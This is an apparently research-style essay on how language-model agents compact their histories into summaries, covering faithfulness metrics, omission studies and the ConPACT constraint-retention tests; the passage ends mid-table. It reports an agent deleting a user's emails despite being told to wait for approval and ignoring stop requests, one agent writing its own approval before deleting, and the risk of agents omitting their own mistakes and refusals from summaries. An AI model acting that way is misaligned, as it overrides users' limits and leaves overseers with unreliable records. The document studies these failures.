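# How faithfully language-model agents summarize their own histories

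## How an agent comes to write its own history

A language-model agent is a program that works on a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and carrying out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. Long tasks produce more text than the model can take in at once. When this happens, most agents have a language model summarize the work so far, drop the older text from the model's input, and continue from the summary. Engineers call this step compaction. Afterwards, the model relies almost entirely on the summary for what the user asked for, what the agent refused to do, where it went wrong and what it promised. The same model usually did the work and writes the summary, so readers need to know how accurate these summaries are and whether the model leaves out the parts that reflect badly on it.

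### The loop and its limit

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a context window, the largest input it can process in one call. Anthropic lists one million tokens for many of its current models. The model retains nothing of the conversation between calls, so the software around it, called the harness, has to resend the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the descriptions of the tools the model may use, and the conversation so far with each call. The full record of the conversation, called the trajectory, contains the user's messages, the agent's messages and reasoning, and the tool calls and their outputs.

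Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe a small example with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for a fix to a TypeError in main.py. The model requests a command that prints the file, and the harness runs it and appends the contents to the conversation. The model traces the error to line 42 and requests a patch, which the harness applies. The model then requests a test run, and the output is so long that the conversation exceeds its length limit. The harness now has to shrink an input that contains the user's request, the decision about the fix and the details of the failing tests, and the model must continue without whatever the harness drops.

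Models reason less well as their input grows, an effect known as context rot, so developers often compact the agent's history well before the context window is full.

### One compaction, step by step

The harness first compares the number of tokens in use with a threshold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts this threshold at 90 to 95 per cent of the context window in most harnesses. Inspect, the evaluation harness of the UK's AI Security Institute, defaults to 90 per cent, according to the institute's *Compaction*. Anthropic's API instead uses a fixed number, 150,000 tokens by default.

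Once the count passes the threshold, the harness or the provider's server sends the model the conversation and a request for a summary. The default request, printed in Anthropic's *Compaction*, includes a notice that the summary will replace the raw history and an instruction to provide "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The standard is usefulness for finishing the task. The request does not require an accurate account of what happened or mention refusals, errors or promises. An older prompt in Anthropic's software kit, since deprecated, did list promises to the user among the things to preserve.

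The model writes a compaction summary, which replaces the old messages. The next call contains the system prompt, the summary and whatever follows it. The agent continues from this input, which does not indicate what is missing.

Agents often keep the whole transcript in storage after summarizing it, so a harness could in principle write a fresh summary from it at every call. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, for a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, doing this with Claude Fable 5 would cost 13 dollars and take about 26 minutes for a single question from the user. Deployed agents therefore give the model the existing summary and leave the transcript in storage.

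### The second summary

Suppose a bookshop owner has an agent move 3,000 stock records into a new database and tells it not to change any prices. An instruction like this, which limits how the agent may do the task, is a side constraint. In the first stretch of work, the owner also asks the agent to add customers' card numbers to the new database, and the agent declines. Later it runs a faulty script that overwrites 40 prices. It restores 38 from a backup and tells the owner in writing that it will list the other two before it finishes. It also decides to match records by ISBN, because some titles exist in several editions.

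When the count reaches the threshold, the model writes its first summary: 1,200 records have been moved, matched by ISBN; prices must not change; a script error overwrote some prices, which have since been restored; and the remaining 1,800 records are next. This is a decent handover note, but it leaves out the refusal and the promised list.

The agent moves another 1,500 records and spends most of its effort on badly formatted supplier addresses. The count reaches the threshold again. This time the compactor (the model and prompt that produce the summary) works from the first summary and the second stretch of the trajectory. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the two stretches and $C$ is the compactor, then

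$$S_1 = C(H_1), \qquad S_2 = C(S_1, H_2).$$

The second expression does not include $H_1$. The refusal and the promised list were in $H_1$ but not in $S_1$, so the compactor cannot put them into $S_2$. It may also drop things from the first summary. The ban on price changes played no part in the second stretch, and a summary that reads "2,700 of 3,000 records moved, supplier addresses cleaned, 300 to go" would look sensible without it.

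Tirmazi and colleagues make the same point in general terms, that each compaction runs on the output of the earlier ones and can only discard more. A fact can still come back from outside the summary if the agent reads it again in a file or the user repeats it. That helps with source code and test results, but a promise or a refusal usually isn't in any file. Salle and colleagues counted the rules that survived in real summaries and found that losses grew as compactions accumulated.

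A real pair of summaries loses detail in the same way. In *Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), a tutorial for Anthropic's customers, a Claude model processes five customer-support tickets. The compaction threshold is set very low, at 5,000 tokens, so that compaction happens twice. The first summary records what the agent's draft replies told two customers. The customer who had reported an invalid tracking number was told that the logistics team would verify it, and the customer who had received the wrong item was told that logistics would arrange the correct one and send return instructions. The second summary omits both promises. For the wrong item, it keeps only the complaint, its category, priority and team, and a note of completion. For the tracking number, it still records that the draft "made no unsupported claims", but not what the draft told the customer.

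We can't conclude much from which half of that entry survived. This is one run, and the tutorial recommends replacing the drafted reply with a brief note once a ticket is complete. The agent had no further work to do on either ticket, but the loss would start to matter if one of the customers wrote back.

That dependence on later events makes compaction hard even for an honest and competent writer. Tirmazi and colleagues formalise it as a game in which the compactor must write a message of limited length before it learns which question will follow, and a second call must then answer from that message alone. They also tested Anthropic's compaction service on a narrow version of the problem. They put 15,000 items into the context, told the service that the only later questions would be whether a given item had been among them, and compacted. The answers afterwards were close to random guessing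 and far worse than those from a standard data structure of the same size. Using a control experiment, they traced the errors to the compaction. Few agents need to remember 15,000 arbitrary items, but the summary failed to preserve the answers even though the service had been told what kind of question to expect.

### What stays word for word

Harnesses differ in how much text they keep as is rather than summarize, and this largely determines what can be lost. The harness puts the system prompt in front of every call, but it often doesn't preserve the user's first message. Salle and colleagues used a version of OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, in which the model continues from the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to carry on. In that setup, a rule in the user's first message survives only if the summary restates it.

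Some agents keep recent turns unchanged and summarise only the older ones. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) describes a coding agent that keeps about the last 20,000 tokens of conversation, roughly 5 to 20 turns. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, also keeps recent messages intact. With Anthropic's API, the developer decides whether to keep them. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends a newer mechanism in which the application requests the summary and can keep the last few turns unchanged. The older mechanism runs automatically at the threshold, and to keep those turns the developer has to pause the process and reinsert them.

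OpenAI has at times chosen which messages to keep by author rather than by age. According to a passage of its earlier documentation, quoted in a developer-forum thread titled *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, compaction kept every user message verbatim and replaced only the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. OpenAI's current guide is less specific, stating only that the compacted window can include retained items.

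After compaction, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also rereads from disk up to five of the files it worked on, choosing the most recently modified. Anthropic advises users to put any rule that must persist in the project's main instruction file. Rules in subfolders' instruction files enter the conversation only when the agent accesses those folders, and are summarized with the rest of the conversation.

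Whether a user's instruction is protected may thus depend on the harness. Each scheme described here protects the developer's text, the user's text, files or the last few turns, but none protects the agent's own older messages.

### Who writes the summary, and who can read it

In the most common setup, the agent's own model writes the summary, and Anthropic's default prompt addresses it as the author of the transcript. Pi instead sends a separate request, which can go to a different model. This request has a new system prompt that describes the model as a "context summarization assistant", and it presents the older conversation as a document to summarize. The difference could matter if models are lenient when summarizing their own work, though if Pi uses the same model, that model is still summarizing text it wrote.

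A smaller model can also write the summary, to save money. When Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write summaries for larger models, some agents scored up to 20 points lower on PaperBench, a test in which agents reproduce machine-learning papers, while others were unaffected.

Some harnesses clear old material by a fixed rule, without having a model summarize it. In the variant that Salle and colleagues built, the harness keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output. It replaces older outputs with a fixed placeholder but leaves the tool's name and arguments visible. This method can lose information but cannot introduce false information, and the placeholder at least shows the model that something was removed. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes options for clearing old tool results and, separately, the model's earlier reasoning in the same way.

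A compactor that runs after the reasoning has been cleared has no record of why the agent did what it did. When Salle and colleagues cleared the reasoning before summarising, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no such drop. They used only three papers and ran each configuration twice per paper, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

When the provider's servers do the compacting, the provider decides what the developer gets back. Anthropic returns the summary as readable text. According to AWS's *Compaction*, Anthropic's newer mechanism also signs the text, and the server rejects the block if it has been changed. A developer who spots a false sentence therefore cannot edit it, and has to add a message after the summary or request a new one. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that its guide calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable",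 so outsiders can study what it preserves only by questioning the model afterwards. Pi stores its summaries as plain text, which also lets a user switch models partway through a session.

### Omission, fabrication, distortion

Summary faithfulness is how well a summary agrees with the trajectory, both in what it states and in what it leaves out. A summary can be unfaithful in three ways, and the bookshop agent can illustrate each.

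An omission is a relevant fact from the trajectory that is missing from the summary. For example, the agent promised to list two prices, but the summary leaves out the promise. Only relevant facts count, because any summary has to leave some facts out. Someone has to decide which facts the agent or its user will need, and reasonable people will disagree.

A fabrication is a statement that nothing in the trajectory supports. The summary would have contained one if it had said that the owner approved the restored prices, because the owner never wrote about them. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), an archived guide for developers, warns that a false statement in a summary can contaminate later behaviour, and its sample prompt tells the model to label uncertain facts as unverified instead of guessing.

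A distortion is based on something in the trajectory but changes its meaning, scope or certainty. The bookshop summary's "overwrote some prices, since restored" is a distortion, because the agent restored only 38 of the 40 prices. Distortion can be hard to distinguish from omission. In this case, the summary is false because it leaves out the two prices the agent didn't restore.

Fabrications, distortions and omissions differ in how easily a reader can catch them. A fabrication has no source in the trajectory, so a search can expose it. A distortion does have a source, so the reader must compare the meaning of the source with that of the summary. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so the reader must first go through the trajectory and list what the summary should include.

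Four kinds of content deserve that effort, because the agent's later conduct and the user's trust both depend on them. The first is refusals. If the summary drops the agent's decision not to copy card numbers, the model will have no record of having declined when it is next asked for them. The second is mistakes, where the most accurate summary can differ from the most useful one. OpenAI's archived guide lists as an advantage of summaries that they "correct or omit prior mistakes". That is sensible if the aim is to stop a model from repeating a wrong idea, but much less so for an owner with two wrong prices in the database. The third is promises to the user, such as the promised list, which bind the agent only as long as some text in its input mentions them. The fourth is the agent's reasons for choosing one course over another. The bookshop summary kept the decision to match by ISBN but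 lost the reason for it, so if matching by title seems more convenient in a later call, the model has no recorded reason against switching.

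## What research on automatic summaries measures, and what it misses

Researchers were comparing machine-written summaries with their sources well before anyone built agents that summarize their own work. They mostly used news articles and concentrated on false statements. Their methods for catching false statements are imperfect but useful. These methods are much less useful for catching omissions, and a compaction summary can leave out a refusal or a promise even when every sentence in it is true.

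### Misreading and inventing

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination, in terms that later researchers still use. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source does not contain. The study used 500 BBC articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, four written by neural networks and one by the BBC's journalist. Three trained annotators compared each summary with its article and marked every stretch of text that the article did not support.

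One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won a Conservative primary for the London mayoral election and would probably face Sadiq Khan of Labour. One system's summary included the phrase "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is an intrinsic hallucination because it wrongly combines a name and an office that both appear in the article. Another gave Goldsmith's first name as Nigel, which is an extrinsic hallucination because the article mentions no Nigel. In a compaction summary, intrinsic hallucinations correspond roughly to distortion and extrinsic ones to fabrication.

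Between 73 and 79 per cent of the systems' summaries contained at least one hallucination, as did 77 per cent of the journalists' summaries. Each journalist's summary was the introductory sentence of its article, where journalists often put background that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Maynez and colleagues therefore argued that a summary may add facts from outside the source if they are true. But over 90 per cent of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations, which add information not found in the source, were wrong.

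The systems are long obsolete, but the question of what a summary may add also applies to agents, and the limits need to be stricter. The annotators could use Wikipedia or a search engine to check added facts. A compactor can safely add that modern ISBNs have 13 digits, but not that the bookshop owner approved the restored prices, because evidence of that approval could only come from the trajectory, which contains none.

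### How the automatic checks work

Entailment checks use a classifier trained on many pairs of sentences to judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Given a document and its summary, the classifier estimates the probability that the document implies the summary. In the BBC study, this probability had a correlation of 0.43 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, reached 0.20 at best.

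In question-based checks, one model writes questions that the summary answers, a second model answers them from the document, and the researcher counts how often the answers match. In the same study, this measure hardly correlated with human judgement (0.04). One system's summary gave "the loss of a coal mine" as the cause of the collapse of a Yorkshire coal mine. The question generated from this sentence was what type of mine had collapsed. The second model answered "coal" from the article, so the sentence passed, although the annotators had found a hallucination in it.

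Questions drawn from the summary can only test what the summary states. To find what it leaves out, evaluators have to draw questions from the document and try to answer them from the summary.

More recent checks use a large language model as the judge. It checks the summary against the source for unsupported statements, sometimes after another model has split the summary into separate claims. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested the trained classifiers and the judges on four collections of summaries that people had already labelled. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a method's success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. No method averaged as much as 78 per cent.

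The FaithJudge method did better by showing the judge model nine other summaries of the same article, with human annotations. On the hardest collection, this raised one judge model's score from 68.8 to 84.0 per cent. The method would be difficult to use on agents because each trajectory happens only once, and nobody has annotated nine other summaries of it.

### Hallucination rates since 2025

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, runs a leaderboard on more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Each model has to summarize each article using only the information in it, and the summary can be at most a fifth of the article's length. Vectara's own detector gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusing to summarize an article does not count against a model.

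In the results released with the current version of Vectara's leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3 per cent. Several more capable models did worse. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, reached 13.6 per cent. Detector errors may explain some of this difference. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, measured the company's open detector at about 67 per cent balanced accuracy, though the leaderboard uses a commercial version.

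*The FACTS Leaderboard*, by Google's Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), tested whether long answers stay within a document that the user supplies, again with language models as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 74.2 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 scored 69.6 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1 and o4-mini 29.3. GPT-5 failed about 30 per cent of the time on this test and somewhat over 10 per cent on Vectara's. The two benchmarks use different tasks and judges, so neither figure is a general hallucination rate for GPT-5.

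Developers have released newer models since, so the numbers will soon be out of date. Vectara's finding that models hallucinated more on longer articles and on more complex ones is probably more lasting. The longest article had 32,000 tokens, about a fifth of the 150,000 at which Anthropic's API compacts by default. Agents' histories are therefore much longer than the articles tested, and hallucination rates were rising with length.

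### Everything true, four facts missing

Nearly all the checks described so far measure precision, the share of a summary's statements that the source supports. Recall, also called coverage, is the share of the source's important facts that the summary states:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported statements in the summary}}{\text{all statements in the summary}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{important facts stated in the summary}}{\text{important facts in the source}}.$$

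Suppose that ten facts from the first stretch of the bookshop agent's work matter, and that the compactor gets the overwritten prices right this time.

| Fact in the trajectory | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| The job is to move 3,000 stock records | yes |
| Prices must not change | yes |
| The owner asked for customers' card numbers to go into the new database | no |
| The agent declined | no |
| 1,200 records have moved | yes |
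| The agent matches records by ISBN | yes |
| It does so because some titles exist in several editions | no |
| A faulty script overwrote 40 prices | yes |
| The agent restored 38 of them from a backup | yes |
| It promised the owner a list of the other two | no |

All six statements in the summary are true, so its precision is 100 per cent and an entailment check would find no errors. It covers six of the ten facts, so its recall is 60 per cent. If the compactor had tried to mention the promise and garbled it, precision would have dropped to six out of seven, or 86 per cent. When only precision is scored, leaving out a fact is therefore safer than trying to include it.

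Maynez and colleagues recognized that a system could get full marks on their entailment measure by copying a document's first sentence and stopping, because a document always implies its own first sentence. *TrueBrief* (2026), which trains small models to summarize, reports that in practice faithfulness scores fell as summaries grew longer, and very short summaries scored well despite containing too little to be useful. Its main measure is therefore the average of a faithfulness score and a completeness score.

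Most researchers know the difference between precision and recall, but they usually use "faithfulness" to mean only precision. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) equates faithfulness with precision and coverage with recall, and reports that measures of one do not capture the other. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as factually consistent "even if it omits specific details". This rule is sensible for judging individual sentences, but it means that a high faithfulness score is no evidence that a summary kept a refusal from the original history. According to *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025), early automatic methods for evaluating long answers also focused on precision and neglected recall.

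When a benchmark scores coverage and contradiction separately, the model that does better on one can do worse on the other. For a set of questions about images in their suite, Cheng and colleagues had human annotators list the essential facts for each answer. Gemini 3 Pro covered those facts in 68.4 per cent of its answers, against 59.9 for GPT-5. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often, in 64.7 per cent of its answers against 57.3. Fewer than half of either model's answers passed both tests. These answers were about images and were not summaries, but they show that neither score can replace the other.

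### Omissions in clinical notes

Medicine has the best evidence on omissions, because many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three human audits of such notes, in which omissions made up 54 to 86.3 per cent of all errors. Nobody has established that omissions make up a similar share of the errors in compaction summaries, but if they do, a check for false statements would miss more than half of those errors.

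Fox and colleagues tested whether a language-model judge could find the omissions. The lead author works at Composo, a company that runs such judges. To make notes with a known gap, the researchers had a model extract the facts from each consultation's transcript, then used that list to repair the note until it was complete. They then removed one fact or, for comparison, added or altered one. This gave them 298 pairs of notes with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration.

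Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, measuring how often each scored a flawed note below the intact version, where 0.5 is chance. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when content had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it had been omitted. Rewording the question, taking votes and automatically optimizing the prompt all failed to produce usable detection. *AbsenceBench*, an earlier paper they cite, found a similar weakness even when models had both the original and the edited document.

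Their explanation is that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. Having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods still detected only 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions and raised a false alarm on 6.2 per cent of intact ones. Both methods failed when the note still mentioned the omitted fact elsewhere.

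The benchmark is stricter than medical practice, where a good note can leave things out. The researchers also planted the errors instead of collecting them. I still expect the basic asymmetry to hold for agents, because their histories are longer than a consultation and contain more that a summary can rightly drop.

Recall is hard to measure against either human-written notes or a model's judgment of what is important. Fox and colleagues checked 98 reference notes by clinicians, drawn from two public collections, against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common kind in the larger collection. Some notes also removed a doctor's uncertainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. A summary of an agent's tentative findings could easily contain the same kind of distortion.

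Importance was also hard to judge consistently. When two frontier models graded how much each detail mattered, they agreed barely more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66. The 60 per cent in the bookshop example also depends on judgement, because someone had to decide that those ten facts mattered and that each should count equally.

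### Two histories with the same summary

No grading scheme can settle in advance which facts will matter, because that depends on what happens after the compaction. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, put this as a short argument. A summary is shorter than the history it replaces, so two different histories can produce the same one:

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \qquad H_1 \neq H_2.$$

Let $H_1$ be the bookshop run as it happened, and let $H_2$ be a run in which the owner never mentioned card numbers. The summary in the table fits both. Now the owner writes, "What did you decide about the card numbers?" After $H_1$ the right answer is that the agent declined to copy them, and after $H_2$ it is that the subject never came up. The model receives identical input in both cases, so it gives the first answer with the same probability $p$ in both. It is wrong with probability $1-p$ after $H_1$ and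 at least $p$ after $H_2$. If the two histories are equally likely, its average error is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}p = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Even a more capable model can't answer a question about something the summary left out, unless it can look the answer up elsewhere. The omission does no harm if the owner never raises the subject again.

A proof by Tirmazi and colleagues helps determine how long a summary must be to avoid such errors. In their compaction game, the compactor writes the summary before it learns the question. They proved that this game is equivalent to one-way communication, a known problem in computer science. In that problem, Alice holds the history and Bob holds a question. Alice may send Bob one message, without knowing the question, and Bob must answer from it. The shortest message that keeps Bob's error below a chosen level is also the shortest summary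 that can do so, so decades of results about one-way communication apply to compaction.

Tirmazi and colleagues give a discouraging example, in which an agent has listed the outside packages a program uses. A user may later ask whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. Since that list could name any package, the summary has to identify the program's packages exactly, which generally takes about as much space as keeping the original list.

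Rewriting can save space compared with keeping selected items word for word. In one constructed case with 1,024 possible items, a free-form message needs 1,024 bits, while a scheme that can only keep or drop whole items needs 10,240. But rewriting also makes fabrication and distortion possible, a risk that plain selection avoids.

The theorem covers only a single compaction, and only questions that don't depend on what the summary contains. It also concerns what is possible in principle, and a model may fall far short of that, as Anthropic's service did with its list of 15,000 web addresses. After compaction, Claude Opus 4.8 answered between 50.5 and 55.5 per cent of the questions wrongly. A Bloom filter of the same size as the summary, the standard data structure for such lists, would have got about a third wrong. With the full list in its context, the model got 2 per cent wrong.

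In all three runs of that experiment, the model did at least write in its summary that it could not store the whole set of addresses, and it described the kinds of address in the set. This notice doesn't restore any addresses, but it gives the model a reason, on the next call, to say that it doesn't know an address or to consult a stored transcript if the harness allows it.

These limits explain why an agent forgets thousands of web addresses, but not why it would forget a refusal. The four facts missing from the bookshop summary would fit into fewer than 200 characters, and the summaries of the web addresses ran to about 1,800. When a short refusal or promise disappears, the more likely cause is that the compactor did not select it.

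Chai and colleagues avoid part of the problem by storing the model's internal computations for the old text and bringing back the parts that seem relevant at each step. On a set of long programming tasks, this raised one model's success rate to 48.4 per cent, from 43.8 per cent with compaction alone. The gain is modest, and the success rate would not reflect a forgotten refusal unless the refusal affected the finished program.

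### When the summary is about its own writer

A news summarizer describes events it took no part in, and a reader who doubts the summary can check the article. A doctor who signs a drafted note was present at the visit. Fox and colleagues found that language-model judges tended to miss omissions, but they cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as plain errors, so the problem doesn't seem to be inherent to reviewing.

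Someone who reads a false statement in a summary of an article can still check the article. Compaction usually has no reader who can check, because the model has nothing to compare the summary with in its next call, and the user may never see it. The agent then treats the false statement as part of its own record of events and acts on it.

The list-then-check method could run before the harness discards the old messages, though this would require extra calls. Existing tests on agents use parts of the method. Retention tests check whether a known instruction is still present after compaction, which measures recall for that one fact. Other tests trace each entry of a summary back to a source, which measures precision.

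Neither measure alone can show whether a compactor favours the agent. Suppose that five of ten equally relevant facts reflect badly on the agent and five are neutral. A summary with 60 per cent recall might keep three of each, or all five neutral facts and only one unfavourable one. Recall is the same in both cases, and every sentence in both summaries can be true. To tell ordinary loss from selective omission, a researcher has to match the two groups of facts for relevance, then calculate recall separately for each over many runs.

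The model under test can't safely do that matching itself. If it classifies its own mistakes as minor details, it will omit them from both the list of important facts and the summary, and the measured recall will go up.

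## An instruction to wait for approval: the email-deletion incident and the ConPACT tests

A researcher can avoid deciding which details matter by planting one instruction in a trajectory and looking for it in the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this thousands of times for *Lost in Context Compaction*. They took the idea from an incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails even though she had told it to wait for her approval.

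### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team. On 23 February 2026, she posted on X that an OpenClaw agent on her Mac mini had deleted her entire inbox without asking for confirmation, and that she had to run to the computer to stop it (Fortune, 2026). The same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to."

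Yue also posted screenshots. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* quotes one in which the agent writes "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". The programmer Simon Willison describes others on his blog. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue told the agent several times to stop, but it kept running commands.

Yue said that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. This is plausible, but it relies on her account. The press coverage reproduces neither the compaction summary nor a log, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* cites Yue as the source for both the deletions and their cause. She had doubts herself, writing afterwards that she might have missed one of the "be proactive" instructions when she removed them from the agent's files before the incident, according to Windows Central's *Meta's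 safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The extent of the damage is also uncertain, since the agent's message to her mentions hundreds of emails, some of them archived.

A lost instruction would not explain why the agent ignored messages that were only minutes old. When Yue later asked whether the agent remembered that she had told it not to act without her approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question contained the instruction, so the model could have written that reply whether or not the summary had kept it.

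### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues built a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens in total, mostly from the public archive of the energy company Enron. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download and run. It could list, read and delete emails. The user's first message asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, and included the words "don't act until I tell you to". The software did not block deletions, so waiting for approval depended on the agent following that instruction.

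When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with Pi's prompt, which OpenClaw also uses. That prompt includes a section for any constraints and preferences the user mentioned. The agent continued from the summary and a scripted message such as "Keep going." No scripted message authorized a deletion.

The researchers ran the first stage 20 times, producing 20 summaries, and continued from each summary with five different wordings of the scripted message. In these 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails afterwards in 30. Five of the 20 summaries, used in 25 of the sessions, still contained the instruction. In another 100 sessions continued from the same summaries, the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the agent deleted emails in 13.

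Of the 30 sessions with deletions, 28 had a summary without the instruction. That gives the following rates.

| After compaction | Sessions | Sessions with deletions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary dropped the instruction | 75 | 28 | 37% |
| Summary retained the instruction | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| User repeated the instruction (all summaries) | 100 | 13 | 13% |

Deletions were more than four times as common when the summary had dropped the instruction. This is consistent with the omission causing them, but the researchers did not choose which summaries kept the instruction, and the summaries may have differed in other ways. In Wang and colleagues' example session, the summary also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions. That change could have led to deletions by itself. The 25 sessions with the instruction also come from only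 five summaries, so the sample is effectively smaller than 25, and both deletions among them could come from the same summary.

The sessions with the repeated instruction are better evidence of cause, because the summaries and the mailboxes were the same and only the instruction differed. Repeating it cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half but not to zero, so a summary that always retained the instruction would not have prevented every deletion. In one of the 13 failures, the agent wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and it eventually deleted eight emails.

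The absence of deletions before compaction also deserves some caution, because the 100 sessions share 20 first stages. An agent that deletes emails in 14 per cent of runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 runs without a deletion. No agent in the experiment worked past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so part of the increase could come from the agents being further into the job.

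The result also depends on the harness. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of compression methods for agents, uses a rule that keeps the system prompt and the first instruction word for word. Under that rule, the instruction in the inbox experiment could not have disappeared. Yue's instruction probably still could have, because she gave it partway through a session, when the agent was already archiving email from other accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

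### How ConPACT works

One instruction and one model are a narrow basis for general claims, so Wang and colleagues built ConPACT, a test suite with 15 handwritten side constraints, three for each of five types.

| Type | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails but never send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass to a tool | Never include the user's name |
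| Process | How it reaches an answer or finishes a task | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several valid options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Reply only in bullet points |

The researchers insert a constraint into an existing history of about 100,000 tokens. The histories come from WildChat (real conversations with ChatGPT), Hermes Agent (an open-source agent's work with tools) and OpenResearcher (an agent's web research on a single question). The researchers test most compactors on 750 cases per collection, combining 50 histories with 15 constraints. They test OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which was expensive to test, on 300 cases per collection, built from 20 longer histories.

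The researchers can put the constraint in the first, middle or last user message, or in several. They can also choose whether to introduce it as "an important constraint" and whether to state that it holds for the rest of the session. In the main tests, they put it in the first user message and state that it holds for the rest of the session, but they don't introduce it as "an important constraint".

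After compaction, GPT-5.4 receives the constraint and the summary and judges whether a reader could still recover the constraint as an instruction. A person who labelled 50 of the summaries reached the same verdict on all 50, and a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, agreed on 98.5 per cent of a larger sample. Checking for a known constraint is much easier than searching for unknown omissions, the task at which Fox and colleagues' judges failed.

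Retention matters only if it affects what the agent does, so ConPACT also has a compliance probe, a new user message with two possible responses, one of which breaks the constraint. For example, if the user has asked to see every message before it is sent, the probe might be a request to email Sarah that the user will be late. The model, gpt-oss-120b in the main tests, then chooses between showing a draft and sending the email.

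A model can pick the right response by luck or habit. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues calculate effective retention (ER):

$$\text{ER} = \frac{c_{\text{comp}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{upper}} - c_{\text{none}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{comp}}$ is the compliance rate after compaction, $c_{\text{none}}$ is the rate with the full history and no constraint in it, and $c_{\text{upper}}$ is the rate when the researchers add the constraint after the summary, directly before the probe. When gpt-oss-120b compacted the Hermes Agent histories with Anthropic's default prompt, these rates were 58.5, 46.1 and 98.3 per cent:

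$$\text{ER} = \frac{58.5 - 46.1}{98.3 - 46.1} = \frac{12.4}{52.2} \approx 0.24.$$

The constraint thus had about a quarter of the effect after compaction that it had when the model read it just before the probe.

Compaction accounts for only part of the missing three quarters. With the constraint in place and the history uncompacted, compliance was only 65.1 per cent, or 0.36 on the same scale. A constraint 100,000 tokens back often had no effect on gpt-oss-120b even when it was still in the history. The two smaller models tested did worse with the full history than with the summary.

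Compaction reduced compliance far more when the model could act freely. For six of the constraints, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b actual tool definitions and let it write its own response. It complied in 73.4 per cent of cases with the full history and 31.8 per cent after compaction, compared with 27.8 per cent when the history contained no constraint. Effective retention fell from 0.63 to 0.06. These rates exclude responses the judge could not classify.

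### How much survived

The table gives the percentage of constraints that each compactor retained. "Anthropic" and "Pi" refer to the prompt.

| Compactor | Hermes Agent | OpenResearcher | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (Anthropic) | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Anthropic) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
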